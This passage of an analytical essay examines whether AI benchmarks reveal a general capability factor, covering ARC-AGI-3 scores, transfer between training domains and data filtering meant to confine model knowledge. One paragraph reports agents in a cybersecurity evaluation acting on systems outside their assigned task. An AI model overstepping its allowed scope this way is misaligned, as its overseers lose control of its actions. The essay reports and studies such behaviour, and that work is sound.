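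*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect with far less preparation. Each model received one example from the benchmark and was then trained on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning, with no separate training data. Afterwards, the model rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark agreed much more closely. This suggests that some of the original disagreement came from how familiar the models were with each task, although two mathematics benchmarks can't show whether the same happens across subjects.

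These results count against one version of the training-choice explanation, in which scores correlate because better-funded developers prepare their models for every benchmark. Uneven preparation seems to hide more of the general factor than it creates. It may also explain some of the specialisation that Krakauer describes, because models that look different when tested as released might look much more alike after equal preparation.

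Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the models share a common ability. Zhang and colleagues tested each copy only on the benchmark it had trained for. If they had also given arithmetic problems to the copy trained on medical questions, they would have measured transfer, which is where the two explanations differ. Their results do show that some models are better starting points for almost any task. A model could be a better starting point because it has more of one common ability, or because it was trained on more text about every subject.

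### What computing power buys

Zhang and colleagues found that the first component rose with the amount of computing power used in the original training. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had already studied this relationship in 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trains by much the same recipe at different sizes. They proposed that within each family

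capability = *θ* × log(computing power) + *ν*

where *θ* and *ν* differ between families. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to capability, and a family with a larger *θ* gains more from it.

The first component fitted this rule closely, with computing power accounting for more than 90% of its variation within each family. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many families have only three to five models. If three models used 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and had capabilities of 0, 1 and 3, the second tenfold increase would add twice as much as the first, which breaks the rule. Yet a straight line fitted to the logarithm of computing power would still account for 96% of the variation.

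The predictions are better evidence. Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones, on tasks that included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Their capability measures, which combined the first three components, predicted these scores much better than computing power alone. In May 2024 they also published predictions for models that did not yet exist, and these held up well on the 20 new models they had to test by September.

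This helps explain why parameter count accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. The computing power used in training depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a small model can use as much as a large one if it trains on more text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters but used a similar amount of computing power.

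The strict form of the contingent world fits these base models poorly. When a developer enlarges a training run, the model gets better at Persian, word puzzles and arithmetic without separate work on each. But the larger run usually contains more text on all these subjects, so the skills could still be separate. We can't tell from Ruan and colleagues' data whether they are, or whether a single ability grows with computing power. Testing this would require keeping computing power fixed while varying how many subjects the training covered.

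Their models were also early ones that had not gone through the later stages of training in which developers now teach many specific skills. The contingent world may describe those stages better than it describes the original training on text. If so, the general factor in current models would come from both a broad improvement with scale and a set of narrower improvements that companies pay for separately.

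Existing scores can therefore settle some of the dispute. General progress over time accounts for part of the correlation between scores, but not all of it. Preparing models for particular tests changes their rankings but doesn't create the general factor, and scale is one of the factor's main sources. The scores can't show whether scale produces one ability or many skills at once, because nearly every model in these studies was trained on text about almost every subject.

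### A test on an unusual task

Burnham suggests a more direct test. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual and that developers have not trained on, even indirectly, and check whether models' scores on it correlate with the general component. If they did, something the models had learned elsewhere must have helped, since developers had not trained them for the task.

The result could be much more informative than another positive correlation between familiar benchmarks, which in the earlier illustration would raise the probability of a common ability only from 50% to about 51%. Suppose a high correlation on the unusual task has a 90% chance of appearing if there is a common ability, and a 40% chance if there isn't, since separate skills can also overlap by accident. A high correlation would then raise the probability of a common ability from 50% to about 69%. A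 low correlation would change it more, reducing it from 50% to about 14%.

The main difficulty is knowing what counts as unusual. Companies rarely publish their training data, and a task that seems strange to people may be common on the web. Testing on new material solves only part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues, for example, measured how well models predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. Base models that did this well also tended to do well on the benchmarks after equal preparation. The texts were new to the models, but they came from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and an archive of scientific papers, which are among the kinds of text most familiar to language models.

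Burnham also suspects a selection effect, because benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. If researchers looked only at well-known unusual tests, they would find too many on which general capability seems not to help. It would be better to choose the tasks before anyone had run a model on them, and to publish all the results. The tasks would also have to be moderately difficult, since a test that every model fails can't correlate with anything.

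Such a test would also need far more than the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested on the picture version of Raven's matrices. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for their correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be almost as high as those between ordinary benchmarks.

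## Whether the general factor covers steering outcomes

The argument against confinement holds only if the general factor includes steering, but most of the tests used to derive the factor require a single answer. A model that picks option C on a chemistry question doesn't have to respond to the results of its choice. In an agentic task, it takes many actions, sees the result of each, and may have to abandon its plan. If scores on agentic tasks correlate with scores on ordinary questions, the factor covers at least some steering.

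Burnham's analysis gave mixed evidence, because agentic benchmarks contributed to the general component but also stood out on the weak second component, which he called "Claudiness".

### Predicting how long a task a model can complete

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared the results with a measure of agentic work. The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

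score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A steeper slope separates similar models more sharply, so with a slope of 2, a model only one unit above the difficulty scores 88%.

A program then searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Testing 179 models on 38 benchmarks would give 6,802 scores, and Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 of them. But the benchmarks had enough models in common to link them all, so even models that were tested on different benchmarks could be compared. The scale's zero and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI now fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

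The formula assumes that one number describes each model, so a successful calculation doesn't prove that one ability exists. The prediction errors are more informative. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. As in Burnham's analysis of much the same data, Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on images. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own domain.

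For agentic work, Ho and colleagues used time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The researchers fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. The line was

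time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This predicts a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, whose capability was 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, whose capability was 2.65. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Of the 38 individual benchmarks, 18 had enough data for the same comparison, and they accounted for a median of 62% of the variation.

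A general index built from many kinds of test predicts success at long software tasks quite well. But only about 26 models seem to have had both an index score and a time horizon, which would leave about ten to test the prediction on. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has tasks that resemble METR's, yet it predicted horizons worse than guessing the average. With so few models, that is probably noise, and it shows how far off the other figures could be.

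The models also come from several years, which makes the two measures agree more closely, as it does with ordinary benchmarks. A stricter test would compare models released within a few months of each other. The index includes SWE-bench Verified and other agentic benchmarks, so it doesn't measure only question answering.

### Two measures that may share a distortion

Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that METR converts results into a horizon with a curve much like Epoch's. The logarithm of a model's horizon therefore nearly restates the share of tasks it completed, with each additional 6% of the tasks corresponding to about one doubling of the horizon. So Ho and colleagues found that scores on one collection of tests predict scores on another. This is another case of the positive manifold, except that one of the collections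 consists of agentic tasks.

Lewis's main warning is about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.35 units of capability a year until April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. METR's time horizons also seemed to grow faster in 2024, doubling every four months instead of every seven. The two results appear to confirm each other, but the tests may have changed at the same time as the models.

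Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. The type of task also changes with difficulty in METR's collection. The easiest quarter of the tasks are single software actions, and most of the rest need many actions in a row. If a model's success rate on single actions rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting ten in a row right rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress would therefore seem to accelerate as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

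Lewis considers this explanation far from proven. It also concerns the size of improvements more than the order of the models, and he thinks benchmarks usually rank models roughly correctly. It still slightly weakens the result about horizons, because if changes in the tests made both measures bend upwards in 2024, a straight line would fit the relationship between them better than if only one had bent.

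### Four abilities instead of one

A single scale of ability works much less well when the comparison includes people. Highly educated people answered about 22% of GPQA Diamond's science questions correctly outside their own field, slightly less than they would get by guessing. Many AI models do far better. But science and engineering graduates scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles that many of the same models did poorly on. On a single scale, whoever has more ability should do better on both tests, so giving people one ability score and a model another cannot reproduce these results.

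In 2026, an extension of Epoch's index gave every model, and several groups of people, four abilities instead of one.

| Ability | Benchmarks most closely tied to it | Best AI models compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science exams and very hard mathematics | Above every group |
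| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, including software engineering | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Older question answering | Reading and common-sense questions | Unclear, since nobody has run the best models on them |

Four abilities predicted withheld scores much better than a single ability did, and one of the four covers agentic tasks. This suggests that tests with one correct answer per question miss part of what makes a model good at steering.

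The division into these four abilities is less certain because only 6% of the possible scores existed. Repeated calculations produced different sets of abilities until the analysis included two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at everything and that each new model in a family is usually better than the last. Even then, four of the ten calculations placed people differently on the agentic scale.

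Separate abilities can also be strongly correlated, and the argument against confinement depends on how strongly agentic ability correlates with the others. This version of the index is poorly suited to measuring that, because assuming that each new release is better than the last tends to make the estimates of all four abilities rise together, whatever the real relationship between them.

Lewis offers a simple explanation for why a single scale can fit people or language models fairly well, but not both together. Human brains are much alike, and so are language models, but people and language models differ from each other in more ways. A system built and trained for a single domain might differ from both, in which case a scale calculated from language models would be a poor measure of its abilities.

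### ARC-AGI-3, a test of steering in unfamiliar games

A benchmark of unfamiliar games comes closer to testing steering on its own. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes puzzle games that a model plays one move at a time on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out what its actions do, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the model can't rely much on what it has read.

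Scores depend on how many actions a model takes compared with people who are also playing the game for the first time. If the human figure for a level is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 40, it scores about 6%. For every game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished all the levels.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. Scores stayed low over the next few months, as Alberto records in his blog essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and then rose sharply.

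| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

These scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. In this harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports results from a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness, and 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

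The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness, and the gain is very large. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8%.

Sol's score also depended heavily on memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%. That is almost five times the earlier 7.8%, rather than the three times OpenAI reports, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

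Either way, the official score was low partly because of what the model lost between moves, and the model could already steer through these games better than the score suggested. A weakness like this doesn't help confine a model's skill, because someone can remove it by changing two settings.

Some harnesses contribute much more than memory. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers who built harnesses after seeing three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but it stayed at 0% on another. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Scores from harnesses that contain such knowledge partly measure the skill of the people who wrote them.

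### General progress or targeted work

If the same ability drives performance on both exam questions and agentic tasks, the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores could be a by-product of general progress. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Memorising the public games wouldn't explain the scores, because official results come from private games with mostly different rules.

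But companies could have trained for games of this type. The format has been public since March, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games and reward a model for solving them. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this "domain-specific overfitting", and its makers believe something like it happened with their two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours those benchmarks use, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmarks nor the colour code.

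Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder considers targeted training plausible and cites Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and was statistically tied with two other models. It worked out the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect these results if Anthropic had trained the model on a particular kind of game.

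The difference in size between the two gains is weaker evidence than it seems. ARC-AGI-3 squares a model's efficiency, so a model that goes from taking four times as many actions as people to taking twice as many raises its score on a level from 6% to 25%. Another benchmark might record the same improvement as a few points. Opus 5's drop below its predecessor doesn't have this problem, but it happened on only one game.

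TNW reports that at launch, Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, although Astra had scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3. If a single ability determined both results, a gain that large should have raised the index score too. Instead, Astra improved at some long tasks and got worse at others, including banking support and scientific programming.

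That fits the view that developers can raise one kind of steering skill without raising everything else. But the comparison covers only two models, and the index may not have been sensitive enough to show a general improvement. Artificial Analysis replaced the index the next day with a version with harder tasks.

Targeted training and general progress may also overlap. A developer who trains a model on thousands of strange games may teach it to explore, test its guesses and recover from mistakes, which are also useful outside games. A company could separate the two effects by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises on games. If both copies did equally well on ARC-AGI-3, general progress would explain the rise in scores. If only the copy that practised did well, its results on other agentic tasks would show whether the skill had spread. Outsiders can't run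 this experiment, but they could test new models on several kinds of unannounced interactive task.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model can steer in open-ended work. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is a human-level general intelligence.

METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had acted in July on systems outside the cybersecurity evaluation they were given. Like the imagined Go system that arranges a late-night phone call to its opponent, they used means outside their assigned task. These agents were general models, so the incident shows that such models can steer across domains, but it is not evidence about narrowly trained systems.

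### Correlated scores and uneven skills

A general factor reflects which models do better than others, but gives little information about how well any of them do. *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* (Paul, 2026) separates these two kinds of claim. Across 264,761 reworded questions, more than 95% of model pairs kept the same order.

Tests with a new structure had a different effect. Between SWE-bench Verified and a harder successor, scores fell from 93.9% to 77.8%, but the models stayed in the same order. Between ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles without interaction, and ARC-AGI-3, they fell from 84.6% to 0.37%. (The 0.37% predates a change in scoring. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original standard, the second-best person on each level, gave too much weight to luck.)

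Rankings on ARC-AGI-3 meant very little at first, since the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. But the SWE-bench result shows how a strong general factor could persist even if every model scored much lower. If every model loses the same number of points when moving from an old test to a new one, the new test has the same correlations with other tests as the old one did. We therefore can't infer from a model's lead on familiar tests how well it will steer in an unfamiliar setting, even if it would still be ahead of its rivals there.

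Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and argue that AI ability is too uneven to measure on any single scale. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes some AI systems as "savants", far better than people at certain things and far worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, which is close to steering.

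They see no neutral way to weight the huge number of possible goals and environments. For example, a chess program and a self-driving car can't do each other's tasks, so which is more intelligent depends on how much weight we give to chess and to driving. A formula could give each system an exact score, but another equally reasonable formula could reverse the order.

They also warn against drawing broad conclusions from one test. An AI system may make an absurd mistake about a picture because it processes images differently from people, just as people fall for optical illusions, and neither error shows a general lack of intelligence. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that a system can cope with everyday situations. By this reasoning, neither the scores below 1% in March nor Astra's 99.9% proved whether the models tested had broad ability.

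However, uneven ability is compatible with a strong general factor. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on law exams, and 4%, 8% and 12% on unfamiliar games. Each model is far better at law than at games, but the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. A single number could rank the models correctly on both tests, but it wouldn't show how poor they all are at games.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is therefore strongest against scales that compare AI with people or animals, or very different AI systems with each other. They say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. The correlations are strong among current language models, so a single scale loses less information about them.

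The example also shows that a general factor doesn't rule out confinement. A system could be excellent at one skill and very poor at another even if the two were perfectly correlated across models. But confinement also requires that the system can't easily acquire the missing skill, and uneven scores don't show that. In March 2026, for example, the best models could hardly play ARC-AGI-3's games. By September, with the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

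## What happens when training is deliberately narrow

Benchmark studies compare models whose developers wanted breadth, so they can't show what a developer who wanted a specialist would get. Experiments can give better evidence, because researchers choose what a system learns and then test it on something else. Some researchers have trained systems in a single domain from the start. Others have given a general model extra training in one domain, or left a subject out of its training.

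### Game programs and AlphaFold

AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from games between strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules. For each position, a neural network produced a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who would win. A search program used these to explore the most promising continuations and choose a move. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the game's actual result. A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network better examples to learn from. By repeating this cycle, AlphaZero became far stronger than any human at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

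The same method worked for all three games, but it produced three separate networks, each trained from random starting values. The chess network chooses among 4,672 coded moves, and the Go network among 362 (one for each point on the board, plus a pass), so neither can express a move in the other's game. Chess games also contain no information about which groups of Go stones are safe, and chess training would never reward a network for learning this.

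In the earlier calculation, *s* was the share of one skill's training that also helps with a second skill. DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks from scratch for chess and Go, so each game needed its full amount of training. We therefore can't tell whether any of the chess training would have helped with Go, and AlphaZero is not evidence about how quickly a narrow system could learn another skill.

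DeepMind's AlphaFold is narrow in a different way. It predicts where a protein's atoms will be once the protein has folded, given its sequence of amino acids, and is often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. It learned this mainly from structures that biologists had already worked out. AlphaFold is a very strong predictor but does almost no steering, because it doesn't choose experiments or try to bring about one shape instead of another. People do the steering when they use its predictions, for example to design a drug.

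People who expect confinement to fail can accept all of this and reply that these domains are bounded. A computer can simulate millions of games of Go exactly, but nobody has an exact simulator of a company. AlphaFold answers one fixed type of question, and biologists can check its answers.

Open-ended work is also hard to learn from scratch. When two copies of a Go program play each other, one wins however badly both play, so the program can learn from even its first games. A long task may offer no such starting point. If it requires 30 correct choices in a row, each from five options, a system that chooses at random will succeed about once in 10²¹ attempts.

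This is one reason why developers who want an agent for a single kind of open-ended work, such as writing software, usually start from a general language model. The model's first attempts are far better than random, so some succeed and further training can build on those. Most specialised agents for open-ended work have therefore been trained broadly, even if they may be used for only one job, so the clearest cases of confined skill come from bounded domains.

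### Mathematical practice and other subjects

Giving a general model extra training in one subject shows whether the improvement spreads to others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics, using about 47,000 problems. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. This copy wrote 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward for each correct answer.

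| Test | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Questions about planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
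| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every other score in the table. Imitation raised the mathematics score almost as much, but it made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Both copies of the model were trained on the same problems, so whether an improvement spreads to other skills depends on the training method as well as the subject.

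Huan and colleagues also examined over 20 models that other developers had trained to reason, and found a similar difference between the two methods. They think this is because reinforcement learning changes a model less. When they asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by imitation filled its reasoning with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", a habit from mathematics that is useful for checking a proof but did harm in this task.

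The biggest improvement outside mathematics was on the planning questions, but it is weak evidence about steering because the starting score seems unreliable. Guessing gets about 25% on a typical test with four options, so a model that scores 10.7% is probably often failing to give its answer in the required form. Both methods also raised the score to nearly the same level, as one would expect if they had mainly taught the model to use that form. In addition, choosing the right answer to a question about a plan is easier than carrying out a plan and changing it when something goes wrong.

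The planning test also strongly affects the paper's measure of transfer, which is the average relative improvement on other reasoning tests divided by the average relative improvement in mathematics. This measure is about 80% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, but would be about 15% without the planning test.

### Six domains compared

Finding out which subjects benefit most from training in others requires training on more than one subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 examples from one of six domains, and tested every model on all six.

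Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when their training examples came from other domains. On logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what code would do without running it, they improved substantially only when they practised that kind of task. The pattern was much the same in larger and smaller models.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the original training text, which contained a lot of mathematics, programming and science. The models already had much of the skill, and almost any practice at reasoning helped them use it. Their results for repeated attempts partly support this. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raises the 5% to 50% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem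 if given enough attempts.

On competition mathematics, the original 7-billion-parameter model matched a version trained on all six domains when each had 64 attempts per problem. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original however many attempts they had. After training, models of both sizes could also solve logic puzzles, about who lives in which house given a list of clues, that the originals had not solved even with many attempts.

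When training on programming improves a model's mathematics, it may be bringing out mathematical skill that the model already had. If so, the improvement is little evidence that one ability drives both skills. It is still a problem for confinement, because a developer who thought the model was weak at mathematics would have been wrong.

Training in other domains also helped with easier mathematics and programming tests much more than with hard ones, and the hardest tasks gained almost nothing. If expert skill depended mainly on one common ability, hard tasks should have benefited too. In a separate comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder mathematics problems scored higher on AIME 2024 than the same model trained on a mixture (21.7% against 15.8%), but lower on short programming tasks (73.1% against 82.3%).

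Other developers' mathematics specialists could be extremely uneven. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, well above the 34.9% scored by the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains. But it scored only 0.5% on the puzzles about houses, compared with 45.2% for the six-domain model. Some of that gap may be due to an unfamiliar answer format, and the six-domain model had been trained on the puzzles. Even so, a developer had made a model much stronger at mathematics without making it good at another task that depends on long chains of deduction.

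A model trained on all six domains together did about as well in each domain as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a specialist to outperform a generalist of equal size, but these specialists had no clear advantage. However, the mixed model received six times as many examples in total, so the result shows that adding other domains did little harm, not that a generalist can match a specialist trained on the same total number of examples.

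### Agents that practise in one environment

None of those six domains required a model to act and respond to the results, so they are poor tests of whether steering skill spreads. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents built on general models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each agent by reinforcement learning in one of five simulated environments, then tested it in all five. The tasks were buying suitable products in an online shop (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting objects in a text game based on Minecraft (TextCraft), doing household chores (ALFWorld) and following instructions in a grid of rooms (BabyAI).

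| Environment where the 7-billion-parameter agent practised | Change in score there (points) | Average change in the other four (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, these agents gained about 41 points where they had practised and 3.4 points elsewhere. The smaller agents gained about 51 and 3.3 points. Nearly all the improvement was where the agents had practised, though the ratio is only a rough guide because different tests don't measure skill on a common scale.

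Skill transferred much more between tasks within the same environment. Practising only the easy WebShop tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. So the agents learned more than the answers to particular tasks, but what they learned was mostly specific to the environment they trained in.

The exceptions help explain why. Practice with the search engine raised the same model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details and picked out the relevant results. Both environments involve searching, so learning to do it in one helped in the other. But practice in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list.

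Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found even less transfer in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained agents built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). Training from two starting points gave them 18 comparisons of an agent's success in an unfamiliar environment before and after practising elsewhere. Success fell in 16 and rose slightly in the other two.

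Sokoban is a useful test of planning because it requires little other knowledge. A player has to think several moves ahead, since a box pushed into a corner can't come out. For agents that started with some laboratory training, practicing Sokoban raised their success at it by about 36 percentage points. Their success in the laboratory fell from 18% to 13%, and at household chores from 21.9% to 20%. Whatever the agents learned about planning in Sokoban did not help them plan experiments or chores.

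Liu and colleagues do report a link between planning and transfer, but it concerns how much skill agents lost. Agents trained in Sokoban and SciWorld kept more of their other skills than those trained in WebShop and ALFWorld. Sokoban and SciWorld required longer sequences of actions and gave a lot of information about each situation. With only four environments, though, many features could explain the ranking. Sequences in ALFWorld averaged 42 steps, nearly as many as the 43.5 in SciWorld, and the researchers did not vary the amount of planning to test its effect.

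In one comparison, practice in WebShop reduced success at household chores from 21.9% to 17%. When the training material contained more information, in the form of irrelevant details such as the colour of a wall, the same practice raised success to 25.8%. The domain alone therefore doesn't determine how far a skill spreads. A small change to the training material can turn a loss in another domain into a gain, and a developer who wanted narrow skill might be able to make changes that have the opposite effect.

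Both studies fit the training-choice explanation better than the view that practice raises one common ability, but they are ambiguous because much of what an agent learns in a new environment may be how to use the controls. ALFWorld, for example, responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an agent that discovers the right commands will improve greatly without becoming better at planning. That improvement can't carry over to an environment with different commands. The agents may still have a common planning ability from their original training that the practice left unchanged.

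What Liu and colleagues saw while preparing their experiments is consistent with this possibility. The general model at first succeeded at almost no WebShop tasks, but 20 steps of reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 34.4%. In SciWorld, its success stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, and the researchers had to show it expert demonstrations first. A general model's weakness can therefore be easy to fix with training in one domain and hard to fix in another, and its initial score doesn't show which.

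The trained agents also kept much of the breadth of the general models they started from, so none was confined to a narrow domain. The experiments show that new skill can stay local when it is added to a broad system, not that the whole system is narrow. The models were small by current standards, and the tasks took at most a few dozen steps. An agent that spends days on a project needs to divide it into parts, keep track of progress and notice its own mistakes, so it may learn habits that are useful in a wider range of tasks.

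### Leaving a subject out

Developers can also try to confine a general model by keeping a subject out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biological knowledge that could be misused. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some, they first removed documents containing several terms from a list of relevant biological vocabulary. The strictest version of this filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, including many harmless ones.

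The filtered models knew much less about the withheld subject. A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the answers, and always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original test. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tried a version in which a model had to judge each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On tests of common sense, reading and knowledge of other subjects, the filtered models did about as well as models trained on the unfiltered data.

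This is hard to reconcile with the strictest common-ability explanation. If a single ability determined all the scores, removing one subject from training should have either lowered every score or barely changed any of them. It is less of a problem for moderate versions, which also allow each test to depend on specific knowledge, just as two equally intelligent people can know very different amounts about medieval law.

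The filtered models also stayed well behind the unfiltered ones through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text. Safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. Training the filtered models further on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used in the original training, so the experiment tested only whether a small amount of further training could add the missing knowledge. The result shows that this knowledge, unlike the WebShop skill, was not already in the model and easy to bring out, but not that acquiring it would take anything close to the effort of training a new model.

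Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This reduced medical skill as much as removing documents did, with less damage to the skills they wanted to keep. Filtering worked better on larger models. For the largest, it slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, meaning that a filtered model was roughly as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

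The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. The unfiltered models made better use of medical text as they grew, while the filtered ones had little of it to learn from. This trend is informative because larger models are better at drawing conclusions from what they have read, so they might have worked out more of the missing subject from chemistry, general biology and everyday life. However, the largest model used only about a hundred times as much computing power as the smallest, so the trend may not continue to the most capable systems.

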